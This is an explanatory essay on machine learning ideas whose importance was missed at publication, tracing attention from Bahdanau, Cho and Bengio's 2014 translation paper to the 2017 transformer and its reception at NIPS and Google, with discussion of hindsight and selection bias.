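# Machine learning ideas whose importance for AI capabilities was not recognized at publication

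## What does it mean for an idea's importance to go unrecognized?

Of the many machine learning methods published each year, a few turn out to have a very large effect on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. An idea's capability significance is the size of that eventual effect, which is separate from the idea's elegance, its rigour, and how often it is cited. Its importance goes unrecognized when the people best placed to see the effect at publication (the authors, the reviewers, the authors' employer, and competing laboratories) miss it or see only a small part of it.

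Several ideas behind today's AI were introduced for a narrower purpose. Attention, a mechanism that lets a program weigh all parts of its input and draw on the relevant ones at each step, was introduced as an aid to machine translation. The transformer, a 2017 design built on attention, also began as a translation system, and most current AI models are based on it. The pattern isn't limited to AI. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg found that people repeatedly failed to foresee the effects of the laser, the radio and the computer, even when these inventions already worked.

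### Training, benchmarks and compute

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is a series of simple arithmetic steps organised in layers. Each connection between one layer and the next has a number called a weight, and the weights determine the network's output for a given input. In a language model, the input is a passage of text and the output is a probability for every possible next word.

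The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In each training cycle, the developers feed in a passage whose next word they know, and a formula measures how far the prediction was from the truth. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced that error, and shifts the weight a little in the better direction. The rule that sets the size of the shift is called the optimizer. After an enormous number of cycles, the weights hold patterns that no programmer put there.

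Developers of large models do this in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they train the model on text and other data from across the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they adjust the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

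Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A translation benchmark might compare a machine's output with human translations. MMLU, a common test for language models, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Benchmarks make comparison easy, but the scores can mislead. Test questions sometimes leak into the training data, so a model can score well from memory, and good results in a controlled setting often overstate practical usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human repair before a real project could use it.

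A single benchmark also covers only one kind of task, so it cannot show that a model has become more capable in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Some evidence supports the idea of general capability. Epoch AI found that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, with a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from different categories. Part of that correlation arises because newer models with more training compute do better on everything.

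How capable a model becomes depends on both compute and method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the standard picture, a line showing capability rising with training compute. Using more compute moves a developer up the line. A better method shifts the line to the left, so the same capability takes less compute and the same compute yields more capability. The factor by which it reduces the compute needed is the method's compute-equivalent gain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, scores far higher on MMLU than the company's older GPT-3, although the two took about the same compute to train. Method here includes the design of the network, the training procedure, and the choice and cleaning of data, which Ho suspects accounts for much of the gain.

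### Three judgments about a paper

Readers can easily confuse three conclusions about a new method: that the paper is good, that the method improves performance on the task it was designed for, and that it will make AI systems more capable in general. A careful reviewer can settle the first by reading the paper. The second requires a fair comparison on the task's benchmark, and the paper normally includes one. The third is much harder to judge because it depends on facts outside the paper and mostly in the future, such as which other tasks people will try the method on and how it will behave with a thousand times more compute.

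*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, reported that it gave better results than earlier designs on two translation tasks after much less training time. The first reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, called it a "quite strikingly different approach" and praised its efficient training and record translation scores. The praise was deserved, but someone could have agreed with all of it without having any opinion on whether the same design would one day write software.

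For most of the underrated ideas behind current AI, colleagues thought the work was sound and believed the results. If they made a mistake, it was only in judging how widely the work would matter. That should temper any blame, because a reviewer who rated a translation paper as a good translation paper had done the job.

A method can also look fine on a narrow measure and do badly on a broad one. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models at Tencent that each differed from a standard design in only one component. A model with one variant of attention had a prediction error within 2.4% of the standard model's, but scored 16 percentage points lower on a set of twelve benchmarks.

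### What people left on record

Four main kinds of evidence show what people believed about an idea when it was published, and Rosenberg's older examples illustrate each one.

Authors' own claims are the most accessible evidence of whether an idea's importance was recognized at publication. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent, for example, was titled "Improvements in Telegraphy". But these claims are hard to interpret, because scientists with high hopes for an idea may claim only what their experiments support, while others exaggerate. A modest abstract may reflect modest expectations or only professional courtesy.

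Expert reviews are useful because people with relevant knowledge wrote them before the outcome was known and had to give reasons. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical as an aircraft engine because it estimated that one would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines. Rosenberg recounts that within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. Because the committee recorded its estimate, later readers can see where it went wrong.

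An employer's next actions are often better evidence than what anyone wrote, because they involved spending money or giving it up. The patent department at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to patent the laser, explaining that light waves had never been important to communications. In AI, the equivalent evidence is whether the company gave the team more people and chips, put the method into products, or let the researchers leave. Inaction can have other causes, though. A company may understand an idea well but hold back because it threatens an existing business.

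The remaining sign of recognition is how quickly rivals adopted the idea, and it depends least on how the authors saw themselves. Western Union, the telegraph company, declined to buy Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Adoption is easy to measure because it can be dated, but a competitor may be slow because it lacks compute, or may adopt the idea quickly and keep that secret.

### Three ways to miss it

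Some ideas turn out to be far more general than the problem that prompted them. British inventors developed the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded it only as a pump. As late as 1956, the computer pioneer Howard Aiken thought that if one machine design served both for solving differential equations and for preparing department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". The transformer was likewise used first for translation, then for other language tasks, and later for images and speech. Such an idea is hard to spot because its first paper describes the original problem, and the people who read it closely are specialists in that problem.

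Other ideas become important only at larger scale. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer in the United States, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. The IBM president Thomas Watson Sr. saw little market for computers in the late 1940s, and Rosenberg argues that he was not far wrong about the machines of the time but failed to foresee their improvement. In machine learning, the corresponding variable is compute. A method may show a slight advantage in a small experiment and a huge one in a large training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes of this kind account for 88% of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers from the older recurrent networks, which read text one item at a time, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of its training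 data. The estimate extrapolates a long way from small experiments, so the exact share is unreliable, but the direction is plausible.

Some ideas matter only in combination with others. Bell's patent lawyers could hardly have seen what the laser would do for telephony, because it was useless there without optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude. Once engineers had both, a transatlantic cable could carry 40,000 conversations in 1988, compared with 138 in the best cable of 1966. Current AI models combine many more ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of just two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many such components seem unremarkable on their own, and it is unclear how to divide the credit among them.

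The economist Timothy Bresnahan similarly defines general purpose technologies as those that are widely used, keep improving, and prompt complementary inventions in the fields that apply them. All of these properties emerge after the invention, so even a reader who understands the original paper correctly may not see them.

### Hindsight and selection

Anyone who looks back at these cases knows how they turned out, and that knowledge distorts judgment. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students read only the account. Others were also told which outcome had happened, but Fischhoff varied that outcome between groups, so most of the reports were false. All of them then estimated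 how likely each outcome had been, given the account. In all 24 comparisons, students who had been told an outcome rated it more likely than the other students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average gap was still 9.2 points.

A third version of the experiment is the most relevant to judging past reviewers and managers. Students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had thought. Guessers who knew the outcome credited the others with more foresight than did guessers who did not know it. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

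The evidence since then is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. A related 1977 study found that people were less surprised by the results of scientific experiments once they knew them. That finding held up in the one replication covered by FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Yet Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little sign of hindsight bias in two experiments on research findings. They suspect that their procedure removed it, because every participant had to explain how the study might have come out differently.

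Hindsight bias is probably real, though its size depends on the setting. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it. In a history of AI, this is a good reason to give a dated review or email more weight than an interview ten years later, when even an honest witness may remember having half known that an idea was important.

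Selection bias is the other problem, and arguably the worse one. Rosenberg acknowledges that he chose his cases from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, and that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A collection of only overlooked successes makes a modest paper with a neat trick look promising. Knowing whether such papers are promising requires also counting the ones that came to nothing.

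Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 published modifications to the transformer under equal conditions and found that most brought no improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 others (their headline figure of 20 includes the unmodified baseline) in models with 1.2 billion weights. Six scored above the baseline by more than chance variation between runs would explain, six scored below it, and seven made no clear difference. After a statistical correction for the number of tests, only two of the improvements remained significant, and one of those failed to train stably in a model with 3 billion weights.

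So the base rate is low, though perhaps not as low as it looks. The Tencent team chose its modifications by hand and did not tune the training settings for each one. Its tests were also small by current standards. One pair of modifications was indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion weights but ranked at the top at 3 billion, so a test at one size can reject an idea that would help at a larger one.

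These difficulties matter for policy because some proposals would require people to judge an idea's importance in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have governments ban the largest training runs and restrict research that advances general AI capabilities, because better methods would otherwise make up for the missing compute. It would exempt work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars. Officials would have to decide whether a project advances general capabilities or serves a specific application before its results are in. This would have been hard with the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 in a paper about translation.

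## Did the authors of attention for translation see how general it was?

The attention mechanism at the centre of the transformer is about three years older than the transformer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) proposed it in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, specifically to fix translation networks' poor performance on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau was then an intern at the University of Montreal, Kyunghyun Cho was a postdoc there, and Yoshua Bengio ran the laboratory.

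### One vector for a whole sentence

In 2014 the standard translation systems were phrase-based. They combined very large tables of matching phrases with other components, which engineers tuned separately. A few groups were trying to replace these systems with a single neural network in two parts, both of them recurrent networks. The first, the encoder, read the source sentence and updated its state, a list of numbers, after each word. The second, the decoder, started from the encoder's final state and produced the translation word by word.

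That final state was a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, so a fifty-word sentence got no more room than a five-word one. Cho had already measured how quickly translation quality fell as sentences grew longer. In a 2015 tutorial, *Introduction to Neural Machine Translation with GPUs (part 3)*, he pointed out how odd the design was, since a zipped file normally grows with the size of the original.

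One test sentence defined an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated the opening correctly and then ended with the French for "based on his state of health". The network with attention got the whole sentence right.

### How the mechanism works

Bahdanau and colleagues let the encoder keep one vector for every source word instead of one for the whole sentence. Two recurrent networks process the sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and the encoder joins their states at each word. The joined state for word *j*, called its annotation and written *h<sub>j</sub>*, describes that word and the words around it. The decoder then does three things before it produces each word of the translation.

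It first gives every source word a score for how relevant it is at this moment. A small network computes the score from the decoder's current state *s*, which reflects the translation so far, and the word's annotation:

*e<sub>j</sub>* = *v*<sup>T</sup> tanh(*W s* + *U h<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *W*, *U* and *v* are weights that the network learns in training, tanh squeezes each number into the range −1 to 1, and multiplying by *v* reduces the result to a single number.

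A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

*α<sub>j</sub>* = exp(*e<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*e<sub>k</sub>*)

Finally the decoder adds up the annotations, each multiplied by its weight, to get a context vector:

*c* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *α<sub>j</sub>* *h<sub>j</sub>*

The decoder predicts the next word from the context vector, its own state and the previous word. Its state then changes, and it computes new scores for the word after that.

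Take the phrase "the man said", which the Montreal model translated as "a dit l'homme", and suppose that the decoder is about to produce "l'". With invented scores of 2 for "the", 1 for "man" and 0 for "said", the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the annotations had only two numbers each (the real ones had 2,000), say (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the context vector would be

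0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 2) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.580).

Most of the weight is on "the", but the weight on "man" matters because the French article (*le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*) depends on the noun that follows. One step earlier, when the decoder was producing "dit", most of the weight would have been on "said".

The training data doesn't mark which words correspond. The whole calculation is smooth, so training can adjust *W*, *U* and *v* along with all the other weights. A rule that picked one source word for each output word would not allow this, because a small change in a weight would usually not change the choice.

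### The results in 2014

Bahdanau and his co-authors trained their networks on 348 million words of parallel English and French text and tested them on 3,003 news sentences. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a human one. In lecture slides, Poupart (2026) simplifies BLEU to the percentage of translated words that appear in the human version, but the full formula also counts matching runs of up to four words and penalises output that is too short. Higher scores are better, and they are comparable only on the same test.

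The networks had a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language and replaced any word outside it with a single placeholder. The authors therefore reported one score for all sentences and another for sentences without unknown words.

| System | All sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Network with attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Network with attention, trained longer | 28.45 | 36.15 |
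| Moses (phrase-based) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added almost nine points to the same kind of network. With attention, a network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words beat a plain one trained on sentences of up to 50. But across all sentences, even after longer training, the network with attention was still nearly five points behind Moses, an established open-source phrase-based system. It passed Moses only on a subset of sentences that favored the network, though Moses had the advantage of another 418 million words of text in one language.

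A rival result made the value of attention harder to judge. A Google team led by Ilya Sutskever had trained a much larger network of the older design, without attention, on eight GPUs and had come close to the best phrase-based translation scores. The Montreal group ran its model on one GPU, and in 2015 Cho presented attention as a solution for someone with a single machine and too little memory for a bigger network. A reader at the time could reasonably have concluded that attention was a substitute for size, and that nobody with enough hardware would need it.

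The gap to the phrase-based systems closed within a year. Cho, Courville and Bengio's *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (2015) reported that a version with a much larger vocabulary scored 34.11 on the same English-to-French task. A combination of several such models scored 37.19, just above the 37.03 of the strongest phrase-based system.

### What the authors expected

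In their 2014 paper, Bahdanau and colleagues had the ambitious goal of replacing the phrase-based translation system outright. Earlier researchers had mostly added a neural network to that system as a component, and the paper called the new approach a "radical departure". They promised little beyond translation. In their conclusion, they described the design as a step towards better translation and "a better understanding of natural languages in general", and the only future challenge they listed was rare words.

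They mentioned other tasks once, when they warned that the amount of computation "may limit the applicability of the proposed scheme to other tasks". The mechanism needs a score for every pair of source and target words, so a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation takes 900 scores, and doubling both lengths quadruples the number. This was manageable for translation.

The name "attention" was an afterthought. The authors called their model RNNsearch because it searches the source sentence. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* found that the term "attention" appears three times in the paper, all in one passage on the fourth page. Bahdanau recalls that Bengio added it in one of the last rounds of editing.

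In an account that Turing Post reproduces, Bahdanau traces the idea to English lessons in middle school, where a pupil's gaze moves back and forth between a text and its translation. Bahdanau first considered a pair of cursors, one moving through each text, but found this too complicated to finish during an internship. The version in which the network learned where to look worked on the first attempt, and the group hurried to publish because it knew that Google was ahead. Bahdanau says of attention's later importance as the basic operation of a network, "I did not have the foresight".

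Cho recalls more confidence in Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026), where he says that he sensed the idea would work when Bahdanau was only halfway through explaining it, and that tests confirmed it three or four days later. He was right, but he was judging whether the method would improve translation, not what it would mean for AI in general.

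Cho gives Bengio credit for something closer to that. Bengio had suggested machine translation to him as one of four possible projects, although Cho had no training in the subject. Cho thinks Bengio may have chosen translation because it combined difficulties that held back other fields too, such as inputs of very different lengths and a training signal that faded over long sequences. If so, Bengio foresaw that the problem was general, but not necessarily that this solution was. Cho is openly guessing about Bengio's reasons twelve years later, and Fischhoff's students credited others with too much foresight in the same situation.

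Cho also describes a demonstration in which users could blank out a word. When the system translated a sentence saying that some unnamed Korea was a friend of the United States, it filled the gap with South Korea, and when the sentence said "enemy" instead, it filled in North Korea. Cho says this convinced him that such models learn about the world from large amounts of text. That was a striking thing to notice in the mid-2010s, but the model's knowledge was due to training on a lot of text at least as much as to attention.

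### Earlier forms

Attention had several precursors, most of them unrelated to translation. Alex Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) described a network that wrote a given text in realistic handwriting. The record of the pen's movement was on average twenty-five times as long as the text, and the data didn't show which part of the movement belonged to which letter. The network placed a "soft window" over the text and moved it along as the pen moved.

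The soft window was already a weighted view of the input, and the network learned where to place it. The window could only move forwards, which suits handwriting, but Bahdanau and colleagues called this a severe limitation for translation because word order differs between languages. They designed a mechanism that could attend to any part of the sentence, so the needs of translation led to a more general method.

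Computer vision researchers had also tried networks that focus on one part of an image at a time, and Bengio says the Montreal group knew a 2010 paper on this by Hugo Larochelle and Geoffrey Hinton. Jürgen Schmidhuber claims priority for an early-1990s design in which one network rapidly rewrites the weights of another. A 2021 paper proved that this design is equivalent to a simplified form of transformer attention. Turing Post concluded that Schmidhuber had a very similar idea but did not make it work, and found no sign that it influenced Bahdanau.

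Two other designs from 2014, neural Turing machines and memory networks, gave a network an external memory and a learned way to look things up in it. Cho wrote in 2015 that they were more or less equivalent to translation with attention, apart from details and intended uses, and wondered what "the ultimate generalization" of them all would be. Bahdanau now thinks attention was inevitable once graphics chips were fast enough. That is plausible, since several groups reached something similar at about the same time. A reader in 2014 therefore had more than one paper from which to guess how widely the mechanism could be used.

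### The spread from 2015 to 2017

Image captioning was one of the first new uses of attention. Xu and colleagues (2015) replaced the encoder with an image-recognition network that produced one vector for each region of a picture, so the decoder could weigh regions as it had weighed words. In a captioning competition run by Microsoft, the model ranked third by human judgment and ninth by BLEU. Cho and colleagues put the difference down to the automatic measures, which match strings of words and ignore meaning.

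Speech recognition was harder, and the 2014 caution about other tasks was partly right. A recording may contain thousands of short frames for a dozen words, and the original scoring formula worked poorly on such long inputs. The Montreal group changed the formula so that each new set of weights also depended on the previous set, which cut the error rate on a standard test from 18.7% to 17.6%. The best earlier purely neural system had reached 17.7%, and a conventional hybrid still led with 16.7%. By July 2015 researchers had also applied attention to describing video clips, parsing grammar, answering questions about a set of facts, and finding short routes between cities.

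Work on the mechanism itself went more slowly. Eleven months after the original paper, Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) wrote in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that they knew of no other study of attention designs for translation. They compared several scoring formulas, including the simplest, the dot product, which the transformer later used in scaled form. In English-to-German translation, attention and a related change raised their network's score from 14.0 to 19.0 BLEU. A combination of eight models scored 23.0, compared with 20.7 for the phrase-based system that had won the 2014 competition.

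Luong and colleagues also worried that weighing every source word might make long texts impractical to translate, so they built a "local" version that considered a window of only 21 words. Like the 2014 paper, theirs treated comparing every output word with every source word as a computational burden to reduce.

The next change was to apply attention within a single text. In *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016), Cheng and colleagues had a recurrent network relate each word of a sentence to the words before it. The network matched or beat the best results on three tasks, and they noted that the idea could apply to other types of network. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) applied this kind of attention, now called self-attention, to the finished states of a recurrent network, where it took less computation. Parikh and colleagues went furthest in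 2016 by dropping the recurrent network altogether, though only for the narrow task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### How much did they foresee?

One could conclude that nobody foresaw how general attention was. The 2014 paper expresses doubt that its method would be useful for other tasks, and Bahdanau has admitted that he did not foresee its generality. His admission is more believable than a claim to have known all along would be, because it goes against his own interest.

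But the doubt lasted less than a year. In July 2015 Cho and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the original paper, stated that future uses "could run the range of AI-related tasks". In the tutorial, Cho said the most surprising and important point was that "there's nothing specific to languages" in the approach, and he suggested trying it on gene expression, protein structure and weather data. These statements are dated, so we know they were not influenced by hindsight. The authors seem to have changed their minds because other people tried the mechanism on other tasks and it worked, which took only months because the experiments were cheap.

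They missed the role attention could play inside a network. Every system in the July 2015 survey combined attention with recurrent networks, often with an image network as well. Cho saw that recurrence was a problem for long texts, since training time grows with length, but looked for a solution in a different learning algorithm. As late as May 2017, *Learning Structured Text Representations* described attention between pairs of words as too shallow to capture the structure of a sentence, and tried to build richer structure into it. The transformer paper, which appeared the following month, instead stacked layers of plain pairwise attention and left out recurrence. Bahdanau remembers telling colleagues when he read it that recurrent networks were dead.

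The early enthusiasm is weak evidence that attention's importance was recognized. Inventors often predict in surveys that their method will be useful for many tasks, and such predictions give little indication of how much the method will improve AI capabilities. The gains reported by 2015 were large in translation, mixed in captioning and small in speech.

In April 2025, a decade after publishing the paper, ICLR made it runner-up for its Test of Time award, behind the Adam optimizer (ICLR, 2025). The Association for Computational Linguistics gave a similar award to the paper by Luong, Pham and Manning (ACL, 2025). Both awards go to papers at least ten years old, so their timing doesn't show when researchers first understood the idea. ICLR praised attention for easing the bottleneck in translation and for later becoming the foundation of transformers and large language models. Only the first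 benefit was visible in 2015. Without the transformer, attention might well have remained a successful accessory to recurrent networks, which is roughly how its authors saw it at the time.

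## How was the transformer received inside and outside Google?

The transformer team kept the attention that Bahdanau and his co-authors had added to a recurrent network, but removed the recurrent network. The idea came from Jakob Uszkoreit, whose group at Google was trying to answer users' questions directly on the search page. Around 2014 he began to argue that self-attention, or attention within a text, could replace recurrence, and he was a co-author of Parikh's 2016 paper, which did this for one narrow task. His collaborators then turned to using the method in search and advertising. Over lunch in 2016, another Google researcher, Illia Polosukhin, complained that search needed models that could respond within milliseconds, and Uszkoreit suggested self-attention.

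Uszkoreit's father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical of the transformer, and Mat Kelcey, a Google engineer, told a member of the team that it might not work. The early versions only equalled the best recurrent networks, so anyone assessing the project then would have seen a neat idea with no measurable gain. The model pulled ahead in 2017, after Noam Shazeer, a Google veteran who had overheard the team talking in a corridor, wrote his own version of the code. The participants gave this account in 2024, when they were already famous, but the early lack of progress is probably real, since people rarely invent a period of being stuck.

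### What the design changed

A recurrent network can't process the tenth word of a sentence until it has finished the ninth. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of similar calculations at once, so processing words one after another wastes most of their capacity. Vaswani and colleagues replaced recurrence with self-attention, which updates the vector for each word by comparing it with every other word in the sentence.

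The network first computes three new vectors for each word by multiplying its current vector by three learned tables of weights. They are the query, the key and the value. To update a word, the network takes its query and multiplies it, number by number, with the key of each word in the sentence, then adds up the products. That sum, the dot product, is the relevance score, and it does the job of the small scoring network in the 2014 design. Softmax again turns the scores into weights, and the word's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. For all the words together, the formula is

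Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d<sub>k</sub>*) *V*

where the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the length of a key. The product *QK*<sup>T</sup> is a table with a score for every pair of words, and a chip can fill it in a single matrix multiplication.

The division by √*d<sub>k</sub>* matters for training. Each key has 64 numbers, and if those numbers vary by about 1, a dot product typically has a size of about 8. Suppose three words score 8, 0 and −8. Softmax would give the first word a weight of 0.9997 and the others almost nothing. A small change in any score would barely move the weights, so the gradients used in training would be very small. After division by 8, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

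The original transformer ran eight of these calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own tables of weights. Different heads can pick up different relations between words. With the total computation held constant, a single head scored 24.9 BLEU on a validation set, eight heads scored 25.8, and thirty-two did slightly worse than eight. A weighted sum comes out the same however the words are arranged, so the transformer also added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position.

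The full model stacks six such layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. In the decoder, a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. Because the correct translation is available during training, the decoder can be trained to predict every word in one pass. When it translates new text, it still produces one word at a time.

Comparing every pair of words took only a modest amount of computation for sentences, though earlier researchers had worried about it. The work in a self-attention layer grows with *n*<sup>2</sup>*d*, where *n* is the number of words and *d* the length of each word's vector, while a recurrent layer's work grows with *nd*<sup>2</sup>. With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that is 1.3 million units of work for self-attention and 13.1 million for recurrence. The advantage reverses for texts much longer than 512 words, and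 "Attention Is All You Need" proposed future work on limiting attention to a neighbourhood of each word.

### Scores and training cost

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight graphics chips. The "base" model, with 65 million weights, took 12 hours to train, and the "big" model, with 213 million, took three and a half days. They compared their results with those of the best earlier systems on two standard translation tests, English to German and English to French.

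| System | German (BLEU) | French (BLEU) | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Several convolutional networks combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
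| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The convolutional network was the transformer's main rival as a replacement for recurrent networks. It computes each word's vector from a window of neighbouring words, so it can also process words in parallel, but it needs several layers to connect distant words.

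The transformer's advantage was real but less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. In translation into German, the base model beat all earlier systems with about a third of the convolutional network's compute. The big model scored higher still, but used as much compute as Google's recurrent system. In translation into French, the big model beat the earlier systems with about a sixth of the recurrent system's compute, but the base model scored below all of them. "Attention Is All You Need" mentions only in passing that bigger models did better, as expected. The largest training runs today use more than four million times as much compute as the big transformer, and nobody could have predicted the effect of that increase from a translation score.

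"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on only one task besides translation, which was parsing, or breaking a sentence into its grammatical phrases. With few changes, the model scored 91.3 out of 100 after training on 40,000 sentences, while the best earlier parser trained on the same data scored 91.7. With 17 million more sentences, many of them labelled by other parsers, it reached 92.7. The paper reported that it beat all earlier systems but one, although the results table shows a second system ahead of it, at 93.0. This was good evidence that the design wasn't specific to translation, but parsing, like translation, turns one sequence of symbols into another.

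"Attention Is All You Need" ends with a brief look ahead, in which the team wrote that they were "excited about the future of attention-based models" and planned to apply them to images, audio and video. Co-author Jakob Uszkoreit recalls that the team obsessed over this passage because they suspected they had something big. An earlier internal design document gives his account a little support, since its title included the phrase "for Various Tasks". None of this mentions the use that later mattered most, which was training a single model on general text and then applying it to almost anything.

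### The reviews and the conference

The first reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS) was enthusiastic enough to spend a long time reimplementing the model. The reviewer wrote that the paper was "already the talk of the community", that people were trying to replicate it, and that an improvement of this kind would "have significant impact on the field of NLP [natural language processing] almost instantly". The same reviewer thought none of the techniques strikingly novel, but credited the authors for the combination and for the details that made it work. One of those details was the schedule for changing the size of the training steps. The reviewer found that the simplest optimizer, which worked for recurrent networks, seemed to fail with the transformer.

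The second reviewer praised the novel design and record scores, but asked for a formal definition of multi-head attention, significance tests, and a direct check of the suggestion that the model handles long sentences well. This reviewer put the improvement at about one BLEU point. That is lower than the two points in the final paper, probably because the reviewers judged an earlier version. The abstract on the conference website gives BLEU scores of 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French. The third reviewer wrote only a few friendly sentences and hoped for a more in-depth version. Niki Parmar, a co-author, remembers one positive review, one extremely positive one and one that amounted to "This is OK", which is consistent with these reviews.

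No reviewer was hostile, and the first reviewer's forecast about language processing was correct. But nobody discussed uses beyond language, and the conference organizers had no particular reason to ask about them.

NIPS (2017) accepted 679 of 3,240 submissions. Of these, 40 got a full talk, 112 a short "spotlight" talk and the rest only a poster. The NIPS (2017) programme lists the transformer paper as a spotlight on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December and as poster 124 that evening. The paper was therefore among the roughly 5% of submissions given a talk of any kind. Popular accounts often mention only the poster, which makes the paper seem more obscure than it was. The three best-paper awards went to other papers, on games with hidden information, a statistical test of how well a model fits data, and a method for controlling variance in training.

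The transformer poster drew a crowd. Uszkoreit recalled that security staff had to send people home when the session closed at half past ten, and that Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, came over to praise the work. Specialists in language processing clearly understood that recurrent networks had a serious competitor.

Early descriptions of the transformer focused on how it avoided the limits of recurrent networks. Polosukhin, who had left Google by then, gave a talk on *Attention Is All You Need* in October 2017. His slides presented the transformer as a remedy for the problems of recurrent networks and ended with translation and parsing results. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, a survey first posted in August 2017 and later revised, gives the transformer one short subsection, which also describes it as a way around the bottleneck of sequential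 processing.

### Google's first response

Google publicized the paper at first. On 31 August 2017 Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, presented the design on the company's research blog as one for "language understanding", a broader label than translation. He reported that it could speed up training by as much as ten times and that the team had already begun to apply it to images and video. In one of his examples, "it" refers to an animal in one sentence and a street in another, and French needs a different pronoun for each. The transformer got both right, but the Google Translate of the time did not. The team also released its code, so any outsider with suitable chips could train a transformer with a few commands. Google also filed provisional patents, as it routinely did, to protect itself rather than to keep others from using the ideas.

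Google's translation service had the most obvious use for the transformer, but it had just finished replacing its whole system with a different kind of model. In a talk on 14 December 2017, Mike Schuster of Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, described how engineers had moved 97 languages from phrase-based translation to a recurrent network with attention. They expected the first launch to take three years and managed it in 13.5 months. The work included cutting the time per sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2. Near the end of *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, Schuster (2017) listed attention-only models, along with convolutional ones, under what might come next from research, and summed up their appeal as "even simpler!"

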